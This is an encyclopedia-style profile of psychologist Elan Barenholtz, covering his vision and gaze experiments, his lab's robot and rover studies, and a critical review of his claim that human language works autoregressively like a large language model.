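# Elan Barenholtz: from vision science to a theory of autoregressive language

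## Who is Elan Barenholtz, and what does the lab he runs with William Hahn do?

Elan Barenholtz is an associate professor of psychology at Florida Atlantic University (FAU) in Boca Raton and a co-founder of its Machine Perception and Cognitive Robotics (MPCR) laboratory. He trained as a vision scientist, studying how people perceive shapes and recognize objects. Outside that field, he draws attention for claiming that language generates itself in people much as it does in a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples. On his MPCR Lab profile, Barenholtz calls language "an autonomous, autoregressive system", meaning roughly that each new word comes from the words before it. He extends the idea to memory and the sense of self, which he thinks people generate in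 sequence rather than retrieve from storage. He writes a newsletter about this, and FAU features his interview on the nature of language with Curt Jaimungal, host of *Theories of Everything*.

### Education and posts

Barenholtz studied psychology at Yeshiva University in New York, then experimental psychology and cognitive science at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he earned a master's degree in 2002 and a doctorate in 2004. The dates come from the CV that Florida Atlantic University attached to a proposal for a doctoral program in neuroscience. Jacob Feldman supervised both theses, which were about shape. The master's thesis was about how people compare the parts of an object, and the doctoral thesis was about what a viewer can learn from an outline as it deforms.

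From 2004 to 2007 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Brown University under Michael Tarr. The two held a $494,352 award from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, to study how people see objects with moving parts. FAU hired him as an assistant professor in 2007 and promoted him to associate professor in 2013, the rank he still holds. Until about 2016 he mostly published experiments on shape, on objects in scenes and on where people look on a talking face. After that he published mostly on other topics, such as rovers, drug molecules and electronic noses, though he continued to run some experiments on people.

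His other post is at FAU's Center for the Future Mind, which opened in November 2020 under the philosopher Susan Schneider to study what AI and brain technology mean for the mind. Augliere, in *Exploring Mind in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Schneider appointed him associate director but gives no year. He was there by 2021, when Florida Atlantic University's *Masterminds* listed him as assistant director. The center is also called the Florida Atlantic University Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society. Its staff list includes him in the core team without the director's title, but his lab profile still gives it.

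### The lab and its two founders

The lab's and university's accounts of the MPCR lab don't give a founding year. It was running by November 2015, when FAU's student newspaper, University Press, published *Researchers are creating their own test subject* (2015). William Hahn, whom the lab lists as its other founder, came to FAU in 2011. If he and Barenholtz founded the lab there together, they did so between 2011 and 2015, while Hahn was still a doctoral student.

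Hahn brought expertise in mathematics and computing. According to his Florida Atlantic University biography, he had worked on neural networks and artificial immune systems before he arrived there, and he received his doctorate in 2016 for work on sparse coding and compressed sensing. Sparse coding describes an image using only a few active elements from a large set, and compressed sensing recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than its size seems to require. He is now an associate professor and directs the university's Center for Complex Systems. Barenholtz brought the habits of an experimental psychologist, who has to infer what goes on inside a subject from its behavior. The title of an early joint paper, from 2015, reflects both backgrounds by describing a sparse neural model for classifying visual motion.

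According to Florida Atlantic University's *People*, Barenholtz co-founded the lab to develop theories about broad properties of the brain and test them in robots. Robots matter because a network that steers one moves the camera with each output, so its behavior determines what it sees next, as an animal's does. A network that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whatever it answers.

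In 2015, Barenholtz told University Press that the lab's machine had "a general purpose brain", unlike Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion and could do nothing else. Over the next few years, the lab's robots performed much narrower tasks, such as driving laps and turning to face a colored wall.

### Robots in place of rats

In October 2019 Barenholtz presented the idea as "robopsychology" at an American Psychological Association conference in Washington. *Science* covered it within days, with a headline about whether robots could be psychology's new lab rats. The argument for it is mainly that researchers have better access to a robot's workings than to an animal's. A researcher who wants to know why a rat turned left can watch the rat or record from a small share of its neurons, whereas in a robot they can read every unit of the network at the moment of the decision.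 The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Using Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence in Robots To Model Cognitive Function* (2019) describes this direct feedback as something no living animal can offer.

Artificial subjects also give experimenters more control. Barenholtz had already said in 2015 that an artificial subject lets scientists "parameterize in ways we can't with live subjects", which means turning the subject's properties into settings. An experimenter can make the network larger or smaller, cut or add connections, or wipe its memory and train it again from the same starting point. Psychologists have long cut connections in rats' brains too, but they cannot restore them or return the animal to its starting point, and no two rats are identical.

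The demonstration was a version of the Skinner box, the chamber in which B. F. Skinner trained animals with rewards and punishments. CAARE's *Thinking Outside the Skinner Box* (2020) describes laptop-sized robots, each with a camera and a neural network, in a box with colored walls. Nobody programmed the robots to face particular colors. When a moving robot faced certain colors, it got a reward signal, which made its network more likely to repeat what it had just done. In time the robots learned to face the rewarded walls.

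CAARE, which campaigns for alternatives to animal experiments, says that the robots performed similarly to animals, but it gives no trial counts or learning curves. Some similarity was to be expected, since computer scientists borrowed this kind of reward learning from the psychology of conditioning. To stand in for a rat, a robot would have to match the rat in ways its designers had not built in, such as its typical mistakes or how fast the habit fades once the rewards stop. The lab did some work in this direction in 2020, when Barenholtz, Hahn and two colleagues published comparisons of how biological and artificial learners tell a walker's gender from gait.

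The robots seem to support a more modest conclusion. If a network with some simple mechanism learns the task, that mechanism is enough to produce the behavior, whether or not rats use it. Going from there to the claim that animals do use it takes further evidence, and Barenholtz's later argument about language depends on the same step.

### One rover, seven networks

The lab had run a similar experiment the year before, though as an engineering project. *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Teti, Hahn and colleagues, 2018, with Barenholtz as last author) tested different neural networks with the same robot, a small off-the-shelf rover with a camera, on an L-shaped foam racetrack measuring 3.56 by 2.34 meters. The rover sent its camera frames over wifi to a computer, where a neural network chose one of four actions (pivot left, pivot right, forward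 or backward), and the computer sent the choice back.

First, several people drove the rover around the track while the computer stored about 250,000 frames, each with the driver's action at that moment. Seven networks then learned to predict the driver's action from the picture. They ranged from a plain network with three hidden layers to image classifiers such as AlexNet, published in 2012. Each network learned from three kinds of input: a single gray frame, a single color frame, or a stack of three gray frames taken at slightly different moments. That made 21 combinations, and each attempted 40 laps, half of them in dim light.

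On the familiar track, most of the networks completed around 95% of laps with their best input, and AlexNet with color frames completed all 40. For a harder test, the team changed the track to an oval, rearranged the room, scattered four unfamiliar objects on the course and used a different rover of the same model. AlexNet fell to 55%, the best score of the seven networks. Two other image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-26, completed 45% and 25%.

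The researchers cared most about what they called the deployment gap. Before any driving, they measured each network's error on about 7,000 recorded frames that it had not trained on, which is the usual way to judge whether a network has learned its task. This error was a poor guide to driving. With the stacked gray frames, VGG-16 and a network called Inception-V3 had the same error, yet VGG-16 completed 95% of its laps and Inception-V3 completed 50%. Across the networks, the error accounted for a bit under half of the variation in lap success on the familiar track and about a third on the changed one.

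Teti and colleagues attribute this to the way a robot's movements change what its camera sees. A slightly odd turn takes the rover to a spot where no human driver had been, so the next picture is unlike anything in the training data. The network is then more likely to err again, and the errors compound. The recorded frames cannot reveal this problem because a human was steering when they were taken.

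The difference between 50% and 95% is 20 laps versus 38, too large to be explained by chance variation between laps. The ranking of the networks is less certain, because AlexNet's lead over VGG-16 on the changed track, 22 laps to 18, could easily be chance. The study also appears to have used one trained copy of each network per input type, so training them again might have changed the order. And because the team changed the track, room, obstacles and rover together, nobody can tell which change lowered performance.

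The study also gives an example of the promised access to the "brain." The team took 50 camera images, flipped every pixel one at a time from dark to light or the reverse, and checked whether the network chose a different action. For AlexNet, an average of 882 single-pixel flips per image changed the chosen action. No flip changed the plain network's choice, but that network drove the worst, so this kind of stability was no advantage.

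The lab published a follow-up on networks that copy human steering, but its focus has since shifted. MPCR Lab's *Message from the Directors* puts LLMs first among its current interests, together with vision-language-action models. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements, so they still go from picture to action like the rover's networks, with language added. The other two interests are unconventional computing and programming language design.

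### Astro and the applied work

Florida Atlantic University's *Meet Astro, FAU's Smart RoboDog!* (2019) introduced Astro, a robot dog, that August. Astro weighed 60 pounds and had a 3D-printed Doberman head with cameras and a microphone. The company DroneData sponsored the project and supplied the walking body, and the lab wrote the software. According to the university's *Who's a 'Good Boy?'*, Astro obeyed "sit", "stand" and "lie down". Nearly all the other abilities in that announcement were still planned, including detecting guns and explosives and searching for hurricane victims. The Coastal Star's *Paws Up for Pets* described Astro as very much a prototype, with the next version due to start learning by the end of the year.

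Barenholtz also worked on the National Drug Early Warning System, a federally funded effort to spot new drugs of abuse, and on using people's gaze and speech to screen for early Alzheimer's disease. In 2020, before ChatGPT appeared, he, Hahn and two students published a method for predicting which molecules bind to a target. It used a transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs.

The MPCR Lab's official home since March 2023 has been the Rubin and Cindy Gruber Sandbox, a 3,400-square-foot AI space in FAU's main library in Boca Raton, built with a $1 million gift, according to the lab's *Celebrating the Rubin and Cindy Gruber Sandbox*. In spring 2026 the lab counted 20 active projects and 14 researchers. According to the same news page, Barenholtz and Hahn spoke together in Waterloo, Ontario, where Barenholtz's talk asked whether human brains are actually LLMs.

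### What a language model does

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the text so far is "The", the program might use these probabilities to pick "dog". It then adds "dog" to the text and runs the model again on "The dog", which might yield "chased". Repeating this might yield "the" and then "cat". This process is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a sequence one item at a time and adds each new item to the input for the next. The probability of the whole sentence is P(The) × P(dog | The) × P(chased | The dog) and so on, where the bar means "given". A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned these probabilities from very large amounts of text.

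A world model is an internal representation of how things outside the system are arranged or behave, which the system can use. A driver who knows a city's street plan can find a way around a closed road, while one who has only memorized a list of turns cannot. Until they reach a closed road, an observer can't tell the two drivers apart. The rover's networks had learned which action goes with which picture, but their laps alone don't show whether they had also learned the layout of the track. Researchers have the same difficulty with LLMs, which can answer questions about geography and history after training on text. Barenholtz addressed this problem in the paper *World Properties without World Models*.

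## What did his experiments on vision and talking faces find?

As a graduate student at Rutgers, Barenholtz helped show that people notice a new dent in a shape's outline much more often than a new bump of the same size. At FAU, he found that people look more at a speaker's mouth when they don't know the language. Other researchers have reproduced the shape result. They have also reproduced the face result with videos of speakers, but not clearly with a speaker in the same room.

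### Dents and bumps

The inward bends in an outline are called concavities, and the outward bends are called convexities. In the outline of a hand, each fingertip is a convexity and each gap between two fingers is a concavity. Concavities tend to mark where one part of an object ends and another begins, because of how solid things join. For example, two balls of clay pressed together have an outline that dents inward where they meet. In 1984 Hoffman and Richards proposed that people divide shapes into parts at the points where the outline bends inward most sharply.

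If they were right, people should be especially sensitive to changes in concavities, since such a change may add or remove a part. Barenholtz, Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Detection of change in shape* (2003) by showing people two shapes and asking whether anything had changed. On every trial, a star-like polygon appeared for 250 milliseconds, then a masking pattern for 200 milliseconds, then a second polygon for another 250. The mask hid the flicker of movement that a change would otherwise produce, so observers had to compare the second shape with their memory of the first. The two polygons were identical on half of the trials. On the rest, one corner, pointing either inward or outward, had appeared or disappeared.

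The observers were more accurate when the corner pointed inward, an advantage that Barenholtz and colleagues call "dramatic". The share of changes that people detect can mislead in such experiments, because someone who always answers "changed" detects every change. Psychologists therefore often use d-prime (d′), which also takes account of false alarms, or reports of a change that didn't happen. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose Ana reports a change on 84% of the trials with a change and 16% of those without one. Those positions are about +1 and −1, so her d′ is about 2. Ben answers "changed" on 84% of both kinds of trial. His d′ is 0 because his answers don't depend on whether anything changed.

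In 2007, psychologists at the University of Leuven in Belgium published a version of the experiment that used smooth curves instead of polygons. The mean d′ was 1.72 for concave changes and 1.42 for convex ones. At those values, someone with Ana's false-alarm rate would detect about 76% of the concave changes and about 66% of the convex ones.

### Why dents stand out

Barenholtz and colleagues left two explanations open. Concave corners may be more noticeable wherever they occur. In 2005, Feldman and Singh, two of the co-authors, worked out a mathematical reason to expect this. A closed outline has to turn through a full circle to meet itself, so overall it bends outward more than inward. An inward bend is therefore less expected, so it carries more information. The other explanation is that a dent stands out only because it changes which parts people see. A dent in the middle of a bump splits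 one part into two, whereas another bump in the same place does not.

*Detection of change in shape and its relation to part structure* (Bertamini and Farrant, 2005) used the same kind of task and supported the explanation based on parts. People were no better at noticing corners just because they were concave. Instead, they noticed changes in the sequence of inward and outward bends along the outline. But they saw only part of each object, through an opening, so they had less information, and a real advantage for concave corners could have been too small to detect.

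The Leuven group showed whole shapes and tested both explanations in one experiment. Ten observers did 640 trials each. On some trials with a change, a corner appeared or disappeared, which altered the sequence of bends. On others, an existing corner only became deeper or shallower, so the sequence stayed the same. Observers more easily noticed corners that appeared or disappeared, as Bertamini would predict. But they also noticed concave changes more easily than convex ones when only a corner's depth had changed. Concave changes therefore have some advantage of their own, and changing the shape's parts adds to it.

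The Leuven group also checked whether the advantage came from where observers were looking. Observers start each trial looking at the middle of the shape, and a dent lies closer to the middle than a bump does. On this explanation, the advantage should have shrunk as the changes got smaller, but it stayed about the same across four sizes of change. It also held for shapes drawn as bare lines. A dent on one side of a line is a bump on the other, so observers must have treated the line as the edge of a solid shape to show any difference. The advantage for concavities is well supported, though it has more than one cause.

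### From infants to adults

The work on faces followed a 2012 study by Lewkowicz and Hansen-Tift. According to NEJM Clinician, they recorded where 179 infants from English-speaking families looked during a 50-second film of a woman speaking English or Spanish. In *Highly proficient L2 speakers still need to attend to a talker’s mouth* ("L2" means a second language), Birulés, Bosch and colleagues (2020) report that four-month-olds looked more at the eyes, while six-month-olds looked equally at the eyes and mouth. At 8 and 10 months, infants looked more at the mouth in both languages. At 12 months, they did so only when the woman spoke Spanish.

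Lewkowicz and Hansen-Tift thought that infants look at the mouth because it lets them see and hear the same speech at once, which helps them learn the sounds of their language and imitate them. The shift to the mouth comes at about the age when babbling starts. By 12 months, infants know the sounds of their own language well and need less help with it. Adults who simply watched and listened to the same films looked more at the eyes.

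An adult hearing an unknown language is in some ways in the same position as the infants. In *Language familiarity modulates relative attention to the eyes and mouth of a talker* (2016), Barenholtz, Lauren Mavica and Lewkowicz tested whether adults in this position also shift their attention to the mouth. Mavica's FAU master's thesis, *Eye fixations during encoding of familiar and unfamiliar language* (2013), had already reported what appear to be the same three experiments.

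In the main experiment, people who spoke only English watched two short videos, each of someone saying a sentence. They then heard one of the sentences again without the picture and chose which video it came from. The sentences were in English, Spanish or Icelandic. Participants could do the task without understanding the words, but only by listening closely to the sounds. They looked at the speaker's mouth significantly longer when they didn't know the language.

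Spanish-English bilinguals then did the task with English and Spanish, and their gaze didn't differ between the languages. This addresses the objection that Spanish speakers might move their lips in a more eye-catching way, because the bilinguals should then have looked at their mouths more too. The study had no such check for Icelandic, which would have required people who knew the language.

In the last experiment, English speakers watched 20 English and 20 Icelandic videos with no task afterward. Again their gaze didn't differ between the languages, and Mavica concluded that the effect depends on people trying to take in the speech. This is a reasonable reading, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. Later experiments also suggest that the effect doesn't require a special task.

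### Tests with longer videos

Birulés, Lewkowicz and colleagues replaced the three-second clips with one-minute children's stories. They tested 23 English-speaking students in Boston and 22 students in Barcelona who spoke Spanish and Catalan. Each group knew little or nothing of the other's language. One actress told the stories in all three languages. Because each group's native language was foreign to the other, neither the actress nor the sound of a particular language could explain a difference between native and foreign speech that appeared in both groups.

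The students expected questions about the stories but didn't have to match any sentences, and they still looked more at the mouth when the language was foreign. The effect was large, with a Cohen's d of 1.05, which is the average difference between the two languages divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. The students looked mostly at the eyes when they heard their own language, and equally at the eyes and mouth when they heard a foreign one. In the 2016 experiment, people had looked more at the mouth even in English. Birulés and colleagues attributed this to the short clips and the matching task, which gave viewers a reason to look straight at the mouth.

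If people look at the mouth because speech is hard to follow, they should do it less as they learn a language. Birulés and colleagues tested this with 76 people who watched a woman speak English. Nineteen were native speakers, and the other 57 were Spanish and Catalan speakers, split evenly between low, intermediate and high levels of English. All three groups of learners looked at the mouth more than the native speakers did. The differences between the learner groups weren't significant, and learners' scores on an English test barely correlated with where they looked (r = 0.07). These results don't fit easily with the 2016 study, in which bilinguals looked at the mouth about equally for both of their languages. Skill in a second language may not affect where people look in the same way as the bilinguals' experience with both languages.

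Grüter, Kim and colleagues (2023) suspected that the 25-question English test had been too crude. In *Language proficiency modulates listeners’ selective attention to a talker’s mouth*, they repeated the experiment in Hawaii with 38 native speakers and 45 learners of English, using two new one-minute videos and combining three measures of English proficiency. In both videos, the less proficient learners looked more at the mouth, as the difficulty explanation predicts. But learners as a group looked at it more than native speakers did in only one video. The choice of video or speaker evidently affects the result, and a study with a single video can't be used to measure how much.

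### Across a table

All of these people were watching a screen, but Viktorsson, Valtakari and colleagues (2023) used a live speaker in *Stable eye versus mouth preference in a live speech-processing task*. Based on the 2016 study, they preregistered the prediction that people would look more at the mouth in an unfamiliar language. An experimenter sat across a table from each of 38 students in Utrecht and read out 25 sentences in English and 25 in Finnish, which none of the students knew. The students had to remember the sentences for a test.

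The researchers measured gaze on a scale from 0 (looking only at the mouth) to 1 (looking only at the eyes). The average was 0.367 for English and 0.318 for Finnish, a difference in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.060, Cohen's d = 0.31). The language may still make a difference face to face, and Viktorsson and colleagues advise caution until someone runs a larger study. But an effect as large as the one in Boston and Barcelona (d = 1.05) would almost certainly have shown up with 38 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from just below zero to about 0.65.

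Several differences between the live and screen studies might account for this. A person across the table can look back at the viewer, unlike a filmed speaker, and Viktorsson and colleagues suggest that the wish for eye contact may have outweighed the tendency to look at the mouth. Even with a filmed speaker, viewers in an experiment described in *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* (Hessels, 2020) looked more at the eyes and less at the mouth when the speaker looked into the camera. Yet the students in Utrecht looked at the experimenter's mouth for about twice as long as at her eyes, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for eye contact. She was, however, reading from a sheet of paper and looked up only at every third sentence, so eye contact was often impossible.

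Viktorsson and colleagues also point out that people can pick up lip movements without looking straight at them. Earlier research found that speech stays intelligible as long as a viewer looks within about 10 degrees of the mouth. Across a table, the speaker's eyes are well within that range, so a student in a quiet room could look at them and still see the lips.

The choice of languages may matter just as much. English was the first language of only one of the 38 students, although all reported speaking it fluently. Birulés and colleagues had found that even very good speakers of a second language look at the mouth more than native speakers do. The students may therefore have watched the mouth more than native speakers would in the "familiar" language too, which would make the difference from Finnish smaller. To separate this from the effect of a live speaker, researchers would have to test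 native speakers with the same sentences, spoken both on a screen and by someone across a table.

The live study found large and stable differences between people. Some students hardly looked at the eyes, while others hardly looked at the mouth. Those who favored the mouth in English nearly always did so in Finnish too (r = 0.86). The students looked at the mouth more while memorizing sentences than while listening to the instructions beforehand, so they adapted to the task. But those who looked at the mouth longer did not remember more sentences, so the study found no evidence that looking at the mouth helps people take in foreign speech.

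### Toddlers do the reverse

The latest study complicates the link with infants. In *The role of attention to the mouth of talking faces for vocabulary* (2026), Lozano, Duszyk-Bogorodzka and colleagues showed 101 Polish and Norwegian toddlers, aged 18 or 24 months, a speaker telling a story in a familiar and an unfamiliar language. The toddlers looked more at the mouth than the eyes overall, and they looked at the mouth more when they knew the language. The 12-month-olds in the 2012 study and the adults in the 2016 study had looked at it more when they didn't know the language.

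Difficulty alone therefore can't predict where people look. Perhaps the mouth is most useful to toddlers when they know enough of a language to learn new words from it, and a completely foreign story is too unfamiliar for that. Toddlers with larger vocabularies looked more at the mouth in the unfamiliar language, which fits this idea. Lozano and colleagues suggest that these children may have been seeking cues in the speaker's lip movements. The idea still needs a direct test, since vocabulary could be linked to other differences between children, such as attention span.

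### Perception as inference

*Increased experience with an unfamiliar language decreases fixations to the mouth* (Mavica, 2014), another FAU experiment, tested more closely what makes adults look at the mouth. English speakers did the matching task with Icelandic sentences, and the same set of sentences was repeated in block after block. The share of looks that went to the mouth fell as the sentences became familiar, then returned to its starting level when new Icelandic sentences replaced them. Tiredness or getting used to the task can't explain the fall, because either would have carried over to the new sentences. Learning what particular sentences sounded like was enough to make participants look at the mouth less.

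Barenholtz's work on shapes and his work on faces both explain perception as inference about the outside world, a view he later rejected. Many different objects could produce the same flat image on the eye, and a listener could divide the sounds of a foreign sentence in many ways. On the inference view, people use the available evidence to work out what is there, such as what parts an object has or which syllables a person is saying. Some evidence narrows the possibilities more than the rest. A concavity shows where two parts of an object meet, and a moving mouth shows which sounds it is making, so it makes sense for people to be sensitive to both.

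The experiments fit this view but don't rule out other explanations. Someone could learn to look at the mouth when speech is hard to follow just because doing so has helped before, much as the lab's robots learned to face the rewarded walls. This habit would produce the same eye movements without any internal representation of how mouths make sounds.

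## Why did he turn to language models, and what does he now claim about language?

Barenholtz turned to language models after realizing that they write fluently just by continuing text. He took this to mean that language doesn't need a model of the world, in machines or in people, and he now thinks that memory and thought probably work the same way. Language models do show that text has enough structure to produce more text, but his evidence that people use this structure to talk is much weaker.

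### The turn

Barenholtz described the change to the biologist Michael Levin in a recorded conversation, Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*. He said his "epiphany" had come about a year and a half earlier, probably in the first half of 2024. The conversation itself probably dates from the second half of 2025, because the notice for *LLMs and the Brain*, a keynote he gave around December 2025, lists a recent video with Levin.

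As a vision scientist, he had learned the Bayesian version of the inference view, in which people combine what they see with what they expect. He had also heard throughout graduate school that neural networks would never explain the mind. Around 2013 or 2014, networks that recognized objects in photographs made him doubt this. Although they only labeled pictures, he saw them as "proto-brains" and began to move from Bayesian theories to building networks.

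Image generators surprised him next, because they picked up the humor and subtext in written requests even though they couldn't write. He decided that they had a real, non-human intelligence. Then he looked at how LLMs produce text, one token at a time, and concluded that "language just continues itself". As far as he could tell, nothing in this process worked out what was true of the outside world, which he had been trained to think a mind must do.

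He made his theory of language public in June 2025 through a series of newsletter essays and an interview on Theories of Everything, *Language Is an Autonomous Organism, Not a Tool* (2025).

### The theory in five claims

1. LLMs produce coherent language from the structure of text alone, without seeing or touching anything the words are about.
2. That structure is therefore enough to produce more language. Barenholtz calls data with this property autogenerative.
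3. Human language works the same way. Perception acts as a prompt, so seeing Levin may lead someone to say "Hey, there's Michael Levin", but language then runs on its own logic.
4. Words do not refer to things in the traditional sense. They relate to other words and lead to further words, images and actions.
5. The brain probably generated sequences like this before language existed. Memory, thought and perhaps cognition in general are generation, not retrieval.

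Barenholtz isn't equally sure of all five. He told Levin that the structure in language is "incontrovertible" and that the extension to the rest of cognition is "more conjectural". Much of his newsletter is nevertheless about the extension. *Syntax is Dead! Long Live Syntax!* (August 2025) presents grammar as something that emerges from generating language, but *Sequences Are All You Need* (December 2025) is about the evolution of memory and cognition, *Ego Death?* (January 2026) about the self, and *The End of the World (Models)* (February 2026) about "the illusion of the internal map". In August 2025 he also extended the idea beyond minds in a livestreamed Wolfram Institute talk, *Language, Autoregression, and the Structure of Natural Computation*, about natural processes in which the next step depends on a longer history and not only on the present state.

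### Is text enough?

The claim that LLMs learn from text alone describes older models better than current ones. GPT-2, from 2019, learned only by predicting text. Companies now also train models on images and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers much as the lab rewarded its robots. In August 2026, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada said on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that predicting text gives a model an astonishing range of latent abilities, which reinforcement learning in particular then assembles into "organized, goal-directed control".

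Barenholtz answers the objection about images by saying that a model can convert a picture into the same kind of internal numbers as words, then generate language as before. He didn't discuss reinforcement learning with Levin. Reinforcement learning barely weakens the claim that text is enough for fluent writing, since models wrote fluently without it. But he can't use the newest models' reasoning as evidence of what text alone can do, because that reasoning also comes from reinforcement learning.

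A deeper objection is that people who could see wrote the text. "Red" turns up near "firetruck" because writers had looked at fire trucks. Phillip Hart, commenting on one of Barenholtz's essays, added that children learn words by connecting them to people and things, and that learners of creoles and Nicaraguan Sign Language partly created the structure they were learning. Those learners can't have got that structure by continuing text that already contained it.

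Barenholtz accepts that people made language. He compares a transformer to jello, which takes the shape of its mold, and says the discovery is about the mold, which is language. This is a fair reply if the claim is only that a system can use the structure of language without access to the world. It doesn't show that the structure arose independently of the world. An LLM may be able to use language without sight because the people who wrote its training text could see.

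In *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026), J. Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor at Goldsmiths in London, and Stephen Cowley, an emeritus professor at the University of Southern Denmark, make a related point from linguistics, though they like much of the theory. They follow the linguist Roy Harris, who saw language as something people do together in a particular situation. On this view, LLMs have revealed the structure of an archive of past language use, not of language itself. They think autogeneration helps explain why any remark leaves so many possible next moves open, but that it can't account for even the simplest act of communication, such as saying "boo to a goose".

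This dispute is partly about what the word "language" means and partly about how much the prompt has to contain. If the prompt has to include what the speaker sees, wants and knows about the listener, then the speaker mostly decides what to say before language generation begins, and language is much less autonomous than Barenholtz suggests.

He also told Levin about some simple, unpublished experiments. He had trained transformers on number sequences such as Fibonacci's (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and the models did very badly. He concluded that transformers can't invent a scheme of their own and succeed with language only because the structure is already in it.

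He gave no model sizes, amounts of data or scores, so it is hard to know what went wrong. His interpretation also fits poorly with his own definition of autogenerative data. Anyone who has the first few Fibonacci numbers and spots the pattern can produce the rest, so the sequence contains what is needed to continue it. The failure may have more to do with what transformers learn easily, for example if the test used larger numbers than the training did. Levin also doubted that simple rules give nothing extra, though he hadn't tried the Fibonacci rule.

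### From machines to people

Even if text is enough for a machine, it doesn't follow that people talk in the same way, just as a robot that learns a rat's task doesn't show how the rat does it.

In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Barenholtz argued that if people produced language by some other means, such as rules of grammar or a connection to the world, it would be "extremely surprising" for text to contain everything needed to continue it. But other processes leave predictable records too. A network trained on the written moves of many chess games could learn to suggest likely next moves, even though the players chose theirs by looking at the board and thinking ahead. Text by people who follow grammar and describe a shared world should also be full of patterns.

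Another reader confronted him with a passage in which the psychologist Keith Holyoak writes that LLMs may solve analogies by mechanisms people don't have, and that they learn from orders of magnitude more data than people do. Barenholtz replied that current training is crude, and that children get a better curriculum, with sights, sounds and things to do. He added that how a system learns may not matter once it has learned. The first reply concedes a lot, because if children need so much less text because they can see and act, then perception helps them learn language, and they don't learn it from the structure of text alone.

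Barenholtz has also conceded that language doesn't have to be produced one token at a time. Diffusion models generate many tokens at once and then refine them, and he told Levin that this would still count as autogenerative. He still thinks people are autoregressive, because they say each word on the basis of the words before it. That is weak evidence, since people can only say one word at a time, even when they are reading from a script. When a reader asked what the human equivalent of a token is, he said he didn't know and that it might not matter much.

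So the case has to rest on evidence from people. In the same exchange Barenholtz cited evidence that people produce and understand speech incrementally, that predictable words take less effort, and that brain activity in imaging studies resembles the internal numbers of LLMs. The resemblance suggests that brains and models carry some of the same information about a text, but they could still produce sentences differently.

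He also cites garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward the wrong interpretation. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) used such sentences, along with ordinary stories, to look at whether changing direction makes language harder to process.

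At each word a model has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that reflects the text so far. Barenholtz drew a straight line through the states at the previous three words, extended it by one step and measured how far the actual state was from that point. He compared this distance with surprisal, the standard measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log P(word | earlier words)

The stories contained about 10,000 words, and 181 people had read them one word at a time. How surprising a word was and how far it went off course were almost unrelated (r = 0.044), and both predicted slower reading. Compared with words that were low on both measures, surprising words that stayed on course took about 4% longer to read, and unsurprising words that went off course took about 0.8% longer. For a word that normally takes 350 milliseconds, those delays are about 14 and 3 milliseconds.

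The garden-path results, from more than 2,000 readers, are less consistent. The distance improved predictions of reading time when surprisal didn't. But in the same layer of the network, a line through three words helped, one through five didn't, and one through seven helped the most. It's hard to see why readers would behave like that. The analysis also accounted for differences between readers but not between the 24 sets of sentences, so a few unusual sentences could have had a large effect on the results.

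Even a solid result would show that readers are sensitive to the direction a text is taking, but not that speakers generate language as LLMs do. According to the preprint, text has a direction because speakers plan a few words ahead, carry out the plan and then plan again.

Sripada supports this argument by pointing out that LLMs, like people, have trouble with garden paths and remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. He thinks these odd similarities point to similar mechanisms. But he also warns against merely counting similarities in behavior, and wants researchers to look inside the models. The size of an effect matters too. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) starts from a mismatch between models and people on garden-path sentences, and tests whether they differ in how many interpretations of a sentence they keep open. If they do, the same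 kind of difficulty could come from rather different processes.

Many linguists would accept part of Barenholtz's case but not his conclusion. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models can inform major questions about how people learn and process language. They reject the view that the models' success makes linguistic theory unnecessary.

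Barenholtz had told a newsletter reader that human language "is also an LLM", but by May 2026 he was stating the claim about people more cautiously. In an essay that month, which Bishop and Cowley quote, he wrote that "it's not that the brain is literally an LLM" and proposed that the brain may exploit the same structure. This version is easier to defend and is compatible with people also using grammar, perception and plans.

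### What words refer to

That essay, Barenholtz's *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, opens by imagining clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone finds an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. This would be a remarkable discovery, but people would still ask what the symbols mean. Barenholtz thinks LLMs put us in this position with our own language. In a model, "red" is a position relative to "orange", "blood" and "stop", with "no meaning stored inside".

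The linguist Emily Bender starts from the same fact but concludes that the models lack something human language has. *Does Writing have a Future?* quotes her 2023 remark that LLMs "have no access to real-world, embodied referents", which she gives as the reason they are bad at facts. Barenholtz thinks the models show that human language never had such access either.

His alternative is that a sentence means what it leads to. "There is a chair in the living room" may lead to a question, a mental image or someone moving the chair. Bishop and Cowley report that in his account people also compare the image with what they perceive. That comparison brings back much of what he wanted to remove. Someone who finds no chair in the living room will say the sentence was false, and a sentence that can be false because of what is in a room is about that room in a fairly traditional sense. Barenholtz could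 answer that the checking happens outside the language system. His claim would then be that people can use words to refer, but words don't refer by themselves.

### Remembering a face

Suppose someone asks Maria what her mother looks like. Barenholtz thinks the question acts as a prompt, and her brain generates an image using connections that experience has shaped. The everyday view is that she looks at a picture stored in her mind, but he thinks no such picture exists. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in Ludditus's hostile blog post *So-called neuroscientist*, he says that remembering a face means being able to generate it. Maria can just as easily picture her mother from the side or making breakfast.

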